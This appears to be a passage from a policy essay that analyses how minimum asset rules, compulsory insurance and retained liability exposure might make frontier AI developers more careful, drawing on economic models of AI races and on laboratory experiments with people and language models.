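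Lenders who can see whether a developer is careful might also charge careful developers lower interest rates. The $5 billion the lenders stand to lose would then encourage care almost as much as if it were the owners' money.

### Firms that an asset rule shuts out

In Shavell's 2005 model, a minimum asset requirement raises average care by excluding the poorest participants, who take the least care. This differs from the cases discussed so far, in which the rule gives a firm more to lose. Here everyone's wealth is fixed, so those who remain are exactly as careful as before.

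Shavell contrasts this with an earlier model by the economist Rohan Pitchford, in which owners respond to the requirement by investing more of their own capital and the firm then takes more care. The requirement could make a developer with eager investors more careful, as in Pitchford's model, but drive a developer that cannot raise the money out of business, as in Shavell's.

Society gains from losing the second developer only if the developer's work is worth less than the harm it is expected to cause. With $50 billion at stake, the developer skips the precaution and imposes $4 billion of expected harm, of which it expects to pay only $1 billion. An asset rule excludes it whatever its planned model is worth, which saves society $1 billion if the model is worth $3 billion but costs society $2 billion if the model is worth $6 billion.

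*The judgment proof problem* calls such rules "undiscriminating" for this reason. Its example is a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected harm is about $100,000. Some owners would pay $100,000 for the right to operate but could not meet a requirement to hold $2 million.

In the 2005 model, some minimum asset requirement is worthwhile if the average benefit of the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes any care. The best requirement is always lower than H, because a firm with assets just below H behaves almost as well as one that could pay in full. Excluding that firm loses useful activity and barely improves safety. Shavell also finds that the best requirement is higher when firms can raise their assets, which favours a stricter rule for developers that can easily attract capital than for those that cannot.

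### Asset rules and compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance excludes fewer firms than an asset requirement, because a firm needs only enough money for the premium. It can also lead the firms that take part to be more careful. Shavell proves that if insurers can observe care and base premiums on it, the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement.

Suppose the law makes the developer with $50 billion buy $150 billion of cover. At a fair price, the premium is about $3 billion without the precaution and $1.5 billion with it. The precaution therefore saves the developer $1.5 billion in premium and $0.5 billion on its own exposure, so it is now worth $2 billion to the developer, the same as to society.

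If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does. A developer with $100 billion and no insurance takes the precaution. With $150 billion of cover, the same developer would pay only the last $50 billion of the harm, so it skips the precaution, which would save it only $0.5 billion.

Paying for the insurance also reduces what a firm has to lose. A developer with $81 billion would take the precaution if uninsured. If it paid $2 billion for $100 billion of cover, a $200 billion disaster would still bankrupt it. But it would have only $79 billion to lose, so the precaution would no longer be quite worth the cost.

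Even when insurers cannot observe care, compulsory insurance may be better than a minimum asset requirement, because it makes firms pay for more of the risk before they start. In Shavell's example, an activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, regardless of the care taken. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 units from the activity and one-third would gain 15, so only the second group should take part. Requiring assets of 50 deters the first group but also excludes anyone in the second who has less. Full insurance costs 10, which deters the first group and allows everyone in the second who can afford the premium to take part.

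He also gives an example in which the asset rule works better than an insurance requirement. A precaution costs 2.49 units and saves a person with assets of 50 2.50 units, so that person takes it. An insurance requirement strict enough to keep out poorer and more careless people would also make this person pay a premium, which would remove the 0.01 advantage of taking care. The example proves that asset rules can be better than insurance, but it depends on so small a margin that it doesn't show how often they are.

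#### What deductibles can do

An insurer that cannot observe care can still leave part of the loss with the policyholder, usually through a deductible, which the policyholder pays on each claim before the insurer pays anything. In the running example, the developer would take the precaution only if the deductible reached $80 billion. A deductible is in effect retained exposure set by the insurer instead of the law, and in either case the policyholder's wealth limits how much of the loss it can bear.

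Insurers can also monitor their customers and reject claims after gross negligence. According to Trout, insurance raises care overall when these measures outweigh the moral hazard, which depends mainly on how much the policy would pay.

By that measure, a policy of $2 billion, the minimum he proposes for frontier developers, would do little to weaken a developer's care about a $200 billion disaster, since the disaster would bankrupt it anyway. The policy would also do little to strengthen that care, because cutting the chance of a $2 billion payout from 2 to 1 per cent should reduce a fair premium by only $20 million. It would matter more for accidents costing less than $2 billion. The developer would lose little beyond its deductible in those accidents, so the insurer's monitoring would have to make up for the developer's weaker incentive to take care.

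#### Whether to forbid insurance

Retained exposure forbids a firm to insure the protected assets. This ban would change little for many firms. If a developer with $50 billion insured itself fully against a $200 billion disaster, three-quarters of its premium would pay for losses it would never have borne without insurance. According to *The judgment proof problem*, a firm that is indifferent to risk would buy no insurance in this position.

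A ban on liability insurance would mainly affect firms that dislike risk enough to buy it voluntarily. It would probably make these firms more careful if insurers could not observe their care, but would remove a useful check on them if insurers could. The Soviet Union prohibited liability insurance, apparently out of fear that insured people would be careless.

### Care that limits the damage

The precaution in the running example makes a disaster less likely. Other precautions reduce the harm it causes, such as a system that shuts down a runaway AI agent within minutes, or an initial release to a few customers. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) reworks Shavell's model for this second kind of precaution.

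A firm that a disaster would bankrupt has no reason to reduce the damage unless it can reduce it enough to survive. In Kim and Koh's model, a firm therefore takes either full care or none. It takes full care only if its assets are at least

H* + x*/p

where x* is the cost of the best level of care, H* is the harm that would remain after taking it, and p is the chance of an accident, which care cannot change.

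Suppose that a containment system costs $0.8 billion and would reduce the harm from a disaster from $200 billion to $120 billion, while the chance of a disaster stays at 2 per cent. The system reduces expected harm by $1.6 billion, twice its cost. But the developer will buy it only if it has at least $160 billion in assets. That is the $120 billion of remaining harm plus $40 billion, which is the system's cost divided by the chance of a disaster. The developer needs the extra $40 billion at stake because it pays for the system whether or not disaster strikes, but would lose those assets only if it does.

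The threshold for this precaution is twice as high as for the one that halved the chance of a disaster, even though the two cost the same and have similar benefits to society. A retention rule of $100 billion would lead a developer to take that earlier precaution but not this one.

This changes the advice on how strict an asset rule should be. Shavell would always admit some firms whose assets fall slightly short of the full harm, because they take nearly full care. In Kim and Koh's model, a firm just below the threshold takes no care, so it may be best to exclude every firm that falls short. The best requirement can exceed the harm that a careful firm would cause.

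Allowing firms to meet the requirement with insurance still does at least as well as insisting on assets alone, though Kim and Koh derive this result by assuming a fixed chance of an accident, which rules out moral hazard. Much of the benefit comes from discouraging firms whose activities are not worth the risk. Care improves only if a firm's assets and insurance cover together reach the threshold.

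### When limited assets lead to too much care

Shavell's model treats care as effort that doesn't reduce a firm's assets. But developers mostly spend money on safety. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) shows that when care costs money, a firm that might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little.

Care can cost a firm less than it costs society because victims cannot collect money the firm has already spent. If a disaster would take everything the firm has left, each dollar it spent on care beforehand leaves a dollar less for the victims. The firm would have lost that dollar in the disaster anyway, so it in effect bears the cost of care only if no disaster happens.

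This discount is small for rare disasters. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent, the discount is worth 1 per cent of the precaution's cost, or $8 million out of $0.8 billion. It lowers the stake at which the developer accepts the precaution from $80 billion to $79.2 billion. Beard's result therefore gives little reason to worry about excessive care at AI developers, unless disasters are much more likely than in this example.

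Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, find a cause of excessive precaution that does not depend on this discount. A firm with limited assets may neglect precautions that limit the damage and overspend on those that make an accident less likely.

Suppose a developer with $150 billion can buy the containment system, and can also pay $0.13 billion for extra testing that reduces the chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. The best plan for society is to buy containment alone, because once the system has limited the harm to $120 billion, the extra testing prevents $0.12 billion of expected harm but costs $0.13 billion.

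The developer does the reverse. It skips containment because its assets are $10 billion short of the threshold, even though it could have paid in full for the $120 billion of harm that would have remained. Without containment, a disaster would cost it all $150 billion, so testing saves it $0.15 billion and it buys the tests. Society ends up $0.73 billion worse off than under the best plan. A developer can therefore spend heavily on testing and still protect poorly against the worst outcomes, and a regulator who judged developers by their testing alone would miss the problem.

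### Future profits as a stake

A developer that fails also loses the profits it would have made later, which economists call its franchise value. Victims cannot collect these profits, but the fear of losing them can still make owners careful. If the developer with $50 billion of assets also expects future profits worth $40 billion today, it has $90 billion to lose and will take the original $0.8 billion precaution without any retention rule.

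A rule that ties up money can reduce this second stake. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) studies banks that can lend prudently or gamble. A successful gamble earns the owners a large profit, while a failed one closes the bank and leaves depositors or their insurer with losses. A capital requirement discourages gambling by putting more of the owners' money at risk. But that money is expensive, so the requirement also reduces the bank's future profits, and a bank with less future profit to lose has more reason to gamble.

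Either effect could be larger for a developer. Suppose it must hold another $10 billion in safe bonds indefinitely. Its shareholders require a 10 per cent return and the bonds pay 4 per cent, as in the earlier example of a bank-style reserve. If the shareholders supply new money, they receive $0.4 billion a year in interest, which is worth only $4 billion to them at a 10 per cent return. The rule ties up $10 billion but raises what they have to lose by only $4 billion, from $90 billion to $94 billion.

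If the developer cannot raise new money, it may have to take the $10 billion from projects that would have earned 20 per cent. Its owners then give up $2 billion a year and receive $0.4 billion, a loss worth $16 billion today. Assuming that a disaster would have destroyed those projects too, the owners' total stake falls to $74 billion, and the developer declines a precaution it would have taken before the rule. A rule that let developers count assets they already use, such as computing hardware, would avoid most of this cost, but those assets might be worth little after an AI disaster.

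In Hellmann and colleagues' model, a capital requirement can make banks prudent, but only if it is inefficiently high. Banks compete for deposits by offering higher interest, which reduces the profits that would otherwise keep them careful. Hellmann and colleagues propose combining a lower capital requirement with a ceiling on deposit rates. Competition among AI developers could similarly reduce their future profits, and it also gives them a reason to hurry, which none of these models includes.

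## What models of the AI race say about liability

A developer deciding whether to delay a release has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. Economists and AI researchers have built several formal models of this problem. Only one includes a penalty resembling retained exposure, but the others help show which of a developer's reasons for hurrying could change under an asset rule.

### Trading safety for speed

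*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures how much the teams mind losing. A disaster leaves every team with 0.

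If no team knows how capable anyone is, each chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. But if two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose complete safety.

In this model, the team that causes the disaster loses no more than the others. Suppose a winner that causes a disaster also loses an amount worth half the prize. Solving the two-team race again with this penalty gives a safety level of 0.83, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 17 per cent. A penalty as large as the prize produces complete safety. These penalties are large, however. Half of a $1 trillion prize is $500 billion.

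*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which a developer that skips safety steps moves faster but alone bears the risk of disaster. Retained exposure would move the real race somewhat closer to this one, because a developer that caused a disaster would bear a personal loss on top of the shared one.

### Why a bigger shared disaster may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two rivals that are each deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at any mental task. The model uses these quantities:

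- V is the value of the system if it works safely.
- π is the chance that it does.
- S is the share of V that goes to the rival that did not deploy first.
- I is the cost of deploying.
- D is the loss that each rival suffers if the system causes a catastrophe.

The rival that deploys first expects to receive

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other expects

SπV − (1 − π)D

Each rival prefers to deploy first when the first amount exceeds the second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both amounts, so it cancels out of the comparison. A catastrophe ten times as large would not change either rival's decision, because each faces the same expected harm whether it deploys or lets the other do so.

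A loss that falls only on the deployer does not cancel. If the deployer must pay D_private after a failure, it prefers to go first only when V is above

V* = [I + (1 − π) × D_private] / [π × (1 − 2S)]

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the rival that comes second gets 10 per cent of the value. With no private liability, V*, the value the system must reach before the rivals deploy it, is $15.6 billion. A private liability of $100 billion triples V* to $46.9 billion.

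The cancellation depends on a rival deploying an equally dangerous system if this developer does not. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country can avoid war by holding back, so the prospect of a larger disaster does deter it. A larger disaster also deters teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, where each team decides how dangerous its own system will be. A developer whose nearest rival is years behind, or much more careful, would therefore have reason to fear even a shared catastrophe.

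#### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

Tan calculates that, in a race where the loser gets nothing, a private liability of 2D would prevent every deployment that leaves the two rivals worse off in total. The figure is 2D because each rival loses D, and it would be higher if it included harm to everyone else.

If D is $1 trillion, no developer could pay this. In the example above, the two rivals jointly gain only if the system is worth more than about $512 billion, but a developer with $50 billion at stake would go first once the system was worth $31 billion. That exposure would prevent harmful deployments of systems worth between $15.6 billion and $31 billion, but not those worth between $31 billion and $512 billion, so it would close about 3 per cent of the gap.

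The liability required is more realistic for smaller disasters. If D were $60 billion, a liability of about $86 billion would be enough in the same example. Tan therefore sees private liability as most useful for severe disasters that society would survive, and argues that even partial liability helps because it raises V*.

How much greater liability exposure helps depends on how dangerous the developer believes its system to be. Each extra $1 billion of exposure raises V* by about $310 million if the developer puts the chance of failure at 20 per cent, but by only $13 million if it puts the chance at 1 per cent. A liability rule would therefore have little effect on the timing of a developer that is confident its system is safe.

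Liability also has to outweigh a very large prize. In late September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company's valuation is only a rough guide to V, its gain from being first. But if V were $1.4 trillion, D_private would have to be about $4.4 trillion to deter a developer, even with a 20 per cent chance of failure.

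#### Paying for a breach instead of a disaster

Tan suggests that the developer deposit the money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. A regulator could then collect before a catastrophe that might leave nobody to sue.

The formula for V* describes a weaker rule, under which the developer pays only if the system fails. In the example, a $100 billion liability that applies after a failure has an expected cost of $20 billion. If forfeiture were certain, it would cost the full $100 billion and raise V* to $172 billion. The developer could avoid this cost by obtaining the certificate, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the quality of the certifier's tests.

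### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates and quantifies developers' reasons for hurrying. Its model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Going faster improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the future value of all three.

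When the three developers race, they spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three, their joint value would be highest at 0.06 per cent. The takeoff would then last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

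Gan measures impatience by how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. A racing developer demands a reduction in cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the takeoff, of about 8.3 percentage points. This has three parts:

- 0.25 points come from discounting, since profits are worth less the later they arrive.
- 0.50 points come from uncounted hazard, since each developer ignores what a catastrophe would cost the other two.
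- 7.5 points come from the contest effect.

Gan calculated the last figure by assuming that racing developers spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability research, then working out how strong the competition must be to explain that share. It is not a measurement of how competitive the industry is. That strength of competition implies that a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33 to 55 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of competition can explain the assumed 50 per cent share. Gan notes that the median AI researcher in surveys puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, though those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed.

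The contest's share of the extra risk from racing also depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes, and on how dangerous the takeoff is:

| | Risk of 75 per cent at full speed | Risk of 25 per cent at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8 per cent | 3.8 per cent |
| Contest's share if removed first | 91 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Contest's share if removed after uncounted hazard | 39 per cent | 20 per cent |
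| Average of the two | 65 per cent | 44 per cent |

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much danger for the same prize. Removing either cause therefore also removes much of the other's effect.

#### Which part an asset rule could reach

Gan did not test an asset rule, so its effect has to be inferred. Such a rule does not change the prize or make developers more patient. It could only make each developer take into account more of the danger it creates.

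The relevant calculation therefore removes uncounted hazard while the contest continues. In the high-risk case, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 33 per cent, which is 61 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. The corresponding share in the low-risk case is 80 per cent. So liability can reduce more than 9 per cent of the extra risk, even though the contest accounts for up to 91 per cent of it.

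Achieving all of this would take an enormous sum, because the cost of extra danger to each developer would have to triple. A more modest rule might raise that cost by a fifth. A developer would then accept a month's delay if it cut the risk by about 6.9 percentage points, instead of 8.3. On Gan's figures, this corresponds to spending about 25 per cent of computing power on capability research, a 22-month takeoff and a 66 per cent chance of catastrophe.

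For a developer with $1 trillion at stake, even the modest rule would require an additional loss of very roughly $100 billion to $200 billion. That loss would have to come from assets that the catastrophe would not have destroyed anyway, such as government bonds that shareholders could otherwise have withdrawn.

A retention rule that increased safety budgets could also make developers race faster, which would offset part of the safety gain. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety research rises from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, racing developers raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited speed.

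#### Making the prize smaller

Tan's remedy for the contest is to give the runner-up a larger share of the prize. This measure and liability each make the other more effective. If the runner-up received 30 per cent of the value instead of 10, the $100 billion liability would raise V* to $94 billion instead of $47 billion.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models developers who agree in advance that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. If the winner in Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race must give away half, and the teams value the donated money at 60 per cent of what it would be worth to the winner, their safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Retained exposure cannot raise safety in this way because it takes nothing from a developer that wins safely.

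### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing.

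Each signatory promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and give an independent board committee oversight of the results. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it might reduce risk by improving safety work, but it would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from going faster.

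A voluntary promise to slow down would also achieve little if only one developer kept it. When one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

The accord could still make an asset rule easier to run, because its outside auditors might provide the safety certificates on which Tan's deposit depends. But the accord does not require developers to publish the audit results, which a regulator would need to see before taking their money.

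### When rivals restrain themselves

Developers might slow down without any rule if each could see and respond to what the others were doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed the level of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

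If this risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they do not race at full speed forever, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, and the firms may race only because each expects the other to. Even when the leader pauses, a firm that has fallen behind keeps racing until it catches up.

Whether the firms do better by racing or by restraint depends on how much extra profit racing brings. Suppose profits would grow by 9 per cent a year if both firms raced and by 3 per cent if both kept pace with safety research. Restraint is then worth more to them only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 6 per cent a year.

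Fudenberg and Koh do not include liability, but they note that firms would restrain themselves more readily if they bore some of society's losses. Extending their calculation suggests that if a disaster also cost each firm assets worth a fifth of its future profits, the risk required for restraint would fall from 6 to 5 per cent a year. An asset rule could therefore lead firms to restrain themselves if they were already close to doing so. In the middle range, it might still fail unless the firms also had some way of agreeing to slow down.

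This is more hopeful than Tan's result because a firm that pauses can reduce the total danger. Its rival sees the pause and may pause too. Reducing danger this way becomes harder when firms can hide their most capable models, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Openness between developers helps in some models and hurts in others. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react later. Gan finds that if all developers published every finding immediately, they would slow to the pace they would choose together, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they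 publish.

### Pressure from customers and investors

Competition can improve the kinds of safety that customers notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a provider that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies using a chatbot. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice damages an agency's reputation, so the agencies spend more on preventing errors than would maximise their combined profits. The provider may spend too little because its fees do not capture the full benefit to its customers.

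Tsoy analyzes everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. Trout expects competition to do little to prevent catastrophes, because a developer that reduced a rare risk might gain no commercial advantage.

Pressure from investors can counteract the incentive to be careful. Trout argues that for many AI start-ups the most obvious threat to survival is falling behind, because a company that misses its growth targets may lose its funding. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. A simple calculation shows why he might be right.

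Suppose a start-up worth $60 billion could delay a release by three months. The delay would reduce the chance of a ruinous disaster by 1 percentage point but raise the chance of a ruinous loss of funding by 5 points. The owners would have an expected gain of $0.6 billion from the lower risk of disaster and an expected loss of $3 billion from the higher risk of losing funding. Making the company's existing assets available to victims would change neither figure, because the owners already expect to lose everything in a disaster.

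A protected reserve would help slightly if the owners could recover it after a commercial failure but not after a disaster. If $20 billion of the company's value were in such a reserve, losing funding would cost the owners only $40 billion. The delay would then cost them $2 billion instead of $3 billion, still more than the $0.6 billion they would gain.

### More to lose and less to spend

An asset rule could slow a developer by giving it more to lose from a disaster, and perhaps by leaving it less cash for computing power. The first effect depends on the developer's view of the risk, but a shortage of cash would slow even a developer that thought a disaster impossible.

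Diverting money from computing power into a liability reserve would probably delay AI progress only modestly. If a developer spends $40 billion a year on computing power for capability research and has to put $10 billion of that into a reserve every year, the result is a permanent cut of a quarter. In Gan's model, a cut of that size extends the takeoff from 18 months to just under 20. The delay is short because research speed rises less than proportionally with computing power, and because computing power keeps growing despite the cut. A single payment into a reserve would cause a shorter delay.

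The cash effect disappears if investors supply the reserve. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion of private funding in September 2026, so a $10 billion reserve might not force a leading developer to cut anything. If money did run short, managers could cut safety research before capability research. A slower release after such a rule would therefore not prove that the developer had become more careful.

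A shortage of cash could also push a weaker developer out of the race. In Gan's main calculations, having two developers instead of three extends the takeoff from 18 to 28 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also find that fewer teams usually means less danger. Excluding poorer firms would therefore have a benefit that single-firm models of care leave out, but it would also make the industry more concentrated.

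### Unequal rivals

Tan shows that a developer that considers itself safer than its rival has an additional reason to go first, since doing so seems to protect everyone. The size of the shared catastrophe, D, then matters again, but a larger D makes such a developer hurry more rather than less. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

This belief can easily outweigh private liability. In the earlier example, where D is $1 trillion and the rival gets nothing for coming second, a developer with a $100 billion liability waits until the system is worth $37.5 billion. If the developer believes its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 77 per cent, V* falls to zero and it no longer waits. A rule that applied to both might narrow the difference in safety by making the rival more careful, but this would affect the developer's decision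 only if it noticed the change.

Differences in capability can have the opposite effect. When the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race know each other's capabilities, a leader with a large advantage is under less pressure to cut safety. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 produces a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 produces one of 0.5. If a fixed reserve burdened start-ups more than a rich technology company, it could widen the rich company's lead and so reduce that pressure.

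### Rivals outside the rule

A rule that covers only some developers may change who deploys first more than it delays deployment. In the example with a $100 billion liability, a covered developer waits until the system is worth $46.9 billion, while a rival outside the rule is willing to deploy first at $15.6 billion. The rival might wait longer because it has less reason to fear that the covered developer will beat it, but the rule gives it no reason to be careful.

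Weil warns that if one country's liability rules were much tougher than those elsewhere, AI development might move abroad. Foreign developers could still be liable for injuries they caused in that country, but victims would struggle to collect from a company with few local assets. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. A country could also require foreign developers to deposit assets before selling to its residents, although this would not affect a developer that sold nothing there. Governments are even harder to deter, because the law often protects them from lawsuits and officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

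Weil also concedes that liability cannot cover the harm a developer causes by spurring on its rivals. If a leading developer publishes details of its model and training data, others may catch up, and the leaders may then rush and take less care. He thinks holding the publishing developer responsible for a rival's accident would be neither fair nor practical. Retained exposure has the same limit, since a developer's reserve is at risk only for harm that the law attributes to that developer.

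## Laboratory experiments on liability and racing

The models in the last two sections assume that developers work out their best move and make it. Experiments can test whether people do this when small sums of real money are at stake. One experiment put people in a race and varied how much they risked by hurrying, but their choices could not hurt anyone outside the race. In several others, people had to pay for harming strangers but were not competing with anyone.

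### A race with a private risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online, paired them up and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points each round. Against a Safe rival, a player earned 2.4 points for choosing Unsafe and 1 for choosing Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, a player earned 2 points for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The leader then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

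A winner who had hurried by choosing Unsafe risked a "setback", which wiped out all their earnings from the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a 60 per cent maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

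This maximum is the nearest thing in the experiment to retained exposure. A retention rule would raise the amount a developer loses in a disaster, while the experiment raised the chance of losing it, but both make an unsafe choice more costly on average. The expected earnings, in points, of players who make the same choice in every round show how much more costly:

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10 per cent | 60 per cent | 90 per cent |
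|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe pays more whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, Safe pays more against a Safe rival, but Unsafe still pays more against an Unsafe one, because a player who always chose Safe would lose the race and earn almost nothing.

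### What raising the risk did

The 340 people who finished the experiment chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time from the second round on when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. The sixfold increase in maximum risk from 10 to 60 per cent went with a fall of about 8 percentage points in Unsafe choices, and the further increase to 90 per cent made no visible difference.

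Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. The groups were too small to rule out a fall of about 5 percentage points in Unsafe choices, but a large fall would have been detectable. In their computer simulation, where players tend to copy whichever strategies earn most, Unsafe choices went from nearly universal to very rare as the maximum risk rose past 60 per cent.

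The difference between 10 and 60 per cent is also uncertain. The experimenters added the 10 per cent group after seeing the earlier results, so players were not randomly assigned across the three risk levels. South Africans made up 69 per cent of that group, 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. The difference is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it is not significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk and allows for players in a pair influencing each other.

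The higher risk may have had a weaker effect because only winners could suffer a setback. A player who chose Safe once and then Unsafe every time would finish half a step behind a rival who always chose Unsafe, and would face no risk. At the 90 per cent level, this would earn 16.6 points on average, compared with 6.8 for tying with the rival. Some players may therefore have chosen Unsafe as a way to avoid the risk of a setback. A real developer that came second could still cause a disaster and owe damages.

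### Rivals and race position

The rival's behaviour predicted players' choices better than the level of risk did. In the main analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. In a different analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, this estimate was less than half as large and fell just short of statistical significance.

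If people copy their rivals, a rule that made one developer more careful could make others more careful too, as in the model where the leader's pause encourages its rival to pause. A developer outside the rule could make others less careful. Copying might also explain why the higher risk had so little effect, since choosing Safe is a poor response to a rival who chooses Unsafe, even when the risk is 90 per cent.

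The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent, so players who were behind took more risks. But the same estimates imply that when both had just chosen Unsafe, each step ahead raised those odds by about 23 per cent. The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from habit, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

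Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the effects they found of rivals and race position come from exploratory analyses and may not be causal. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. It also left out harm to outsiders.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. The models also differed in how they responded to risk:

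| Player | Unsafe choices at 10 per cent maximum risk | At 60 per cent | At 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from the second round) | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It and the Gemini models responded to exposure much as supporters of a retention rule would hope, but the two OpenAI models barely responded.

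These results are weak evidence of how companies would behave, because the wording of the prompt affected them so much. Describing the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For most models, that was more than the whole effect of changing the actual risk.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move changed the state of the race and 17 per cent about expected earnings.

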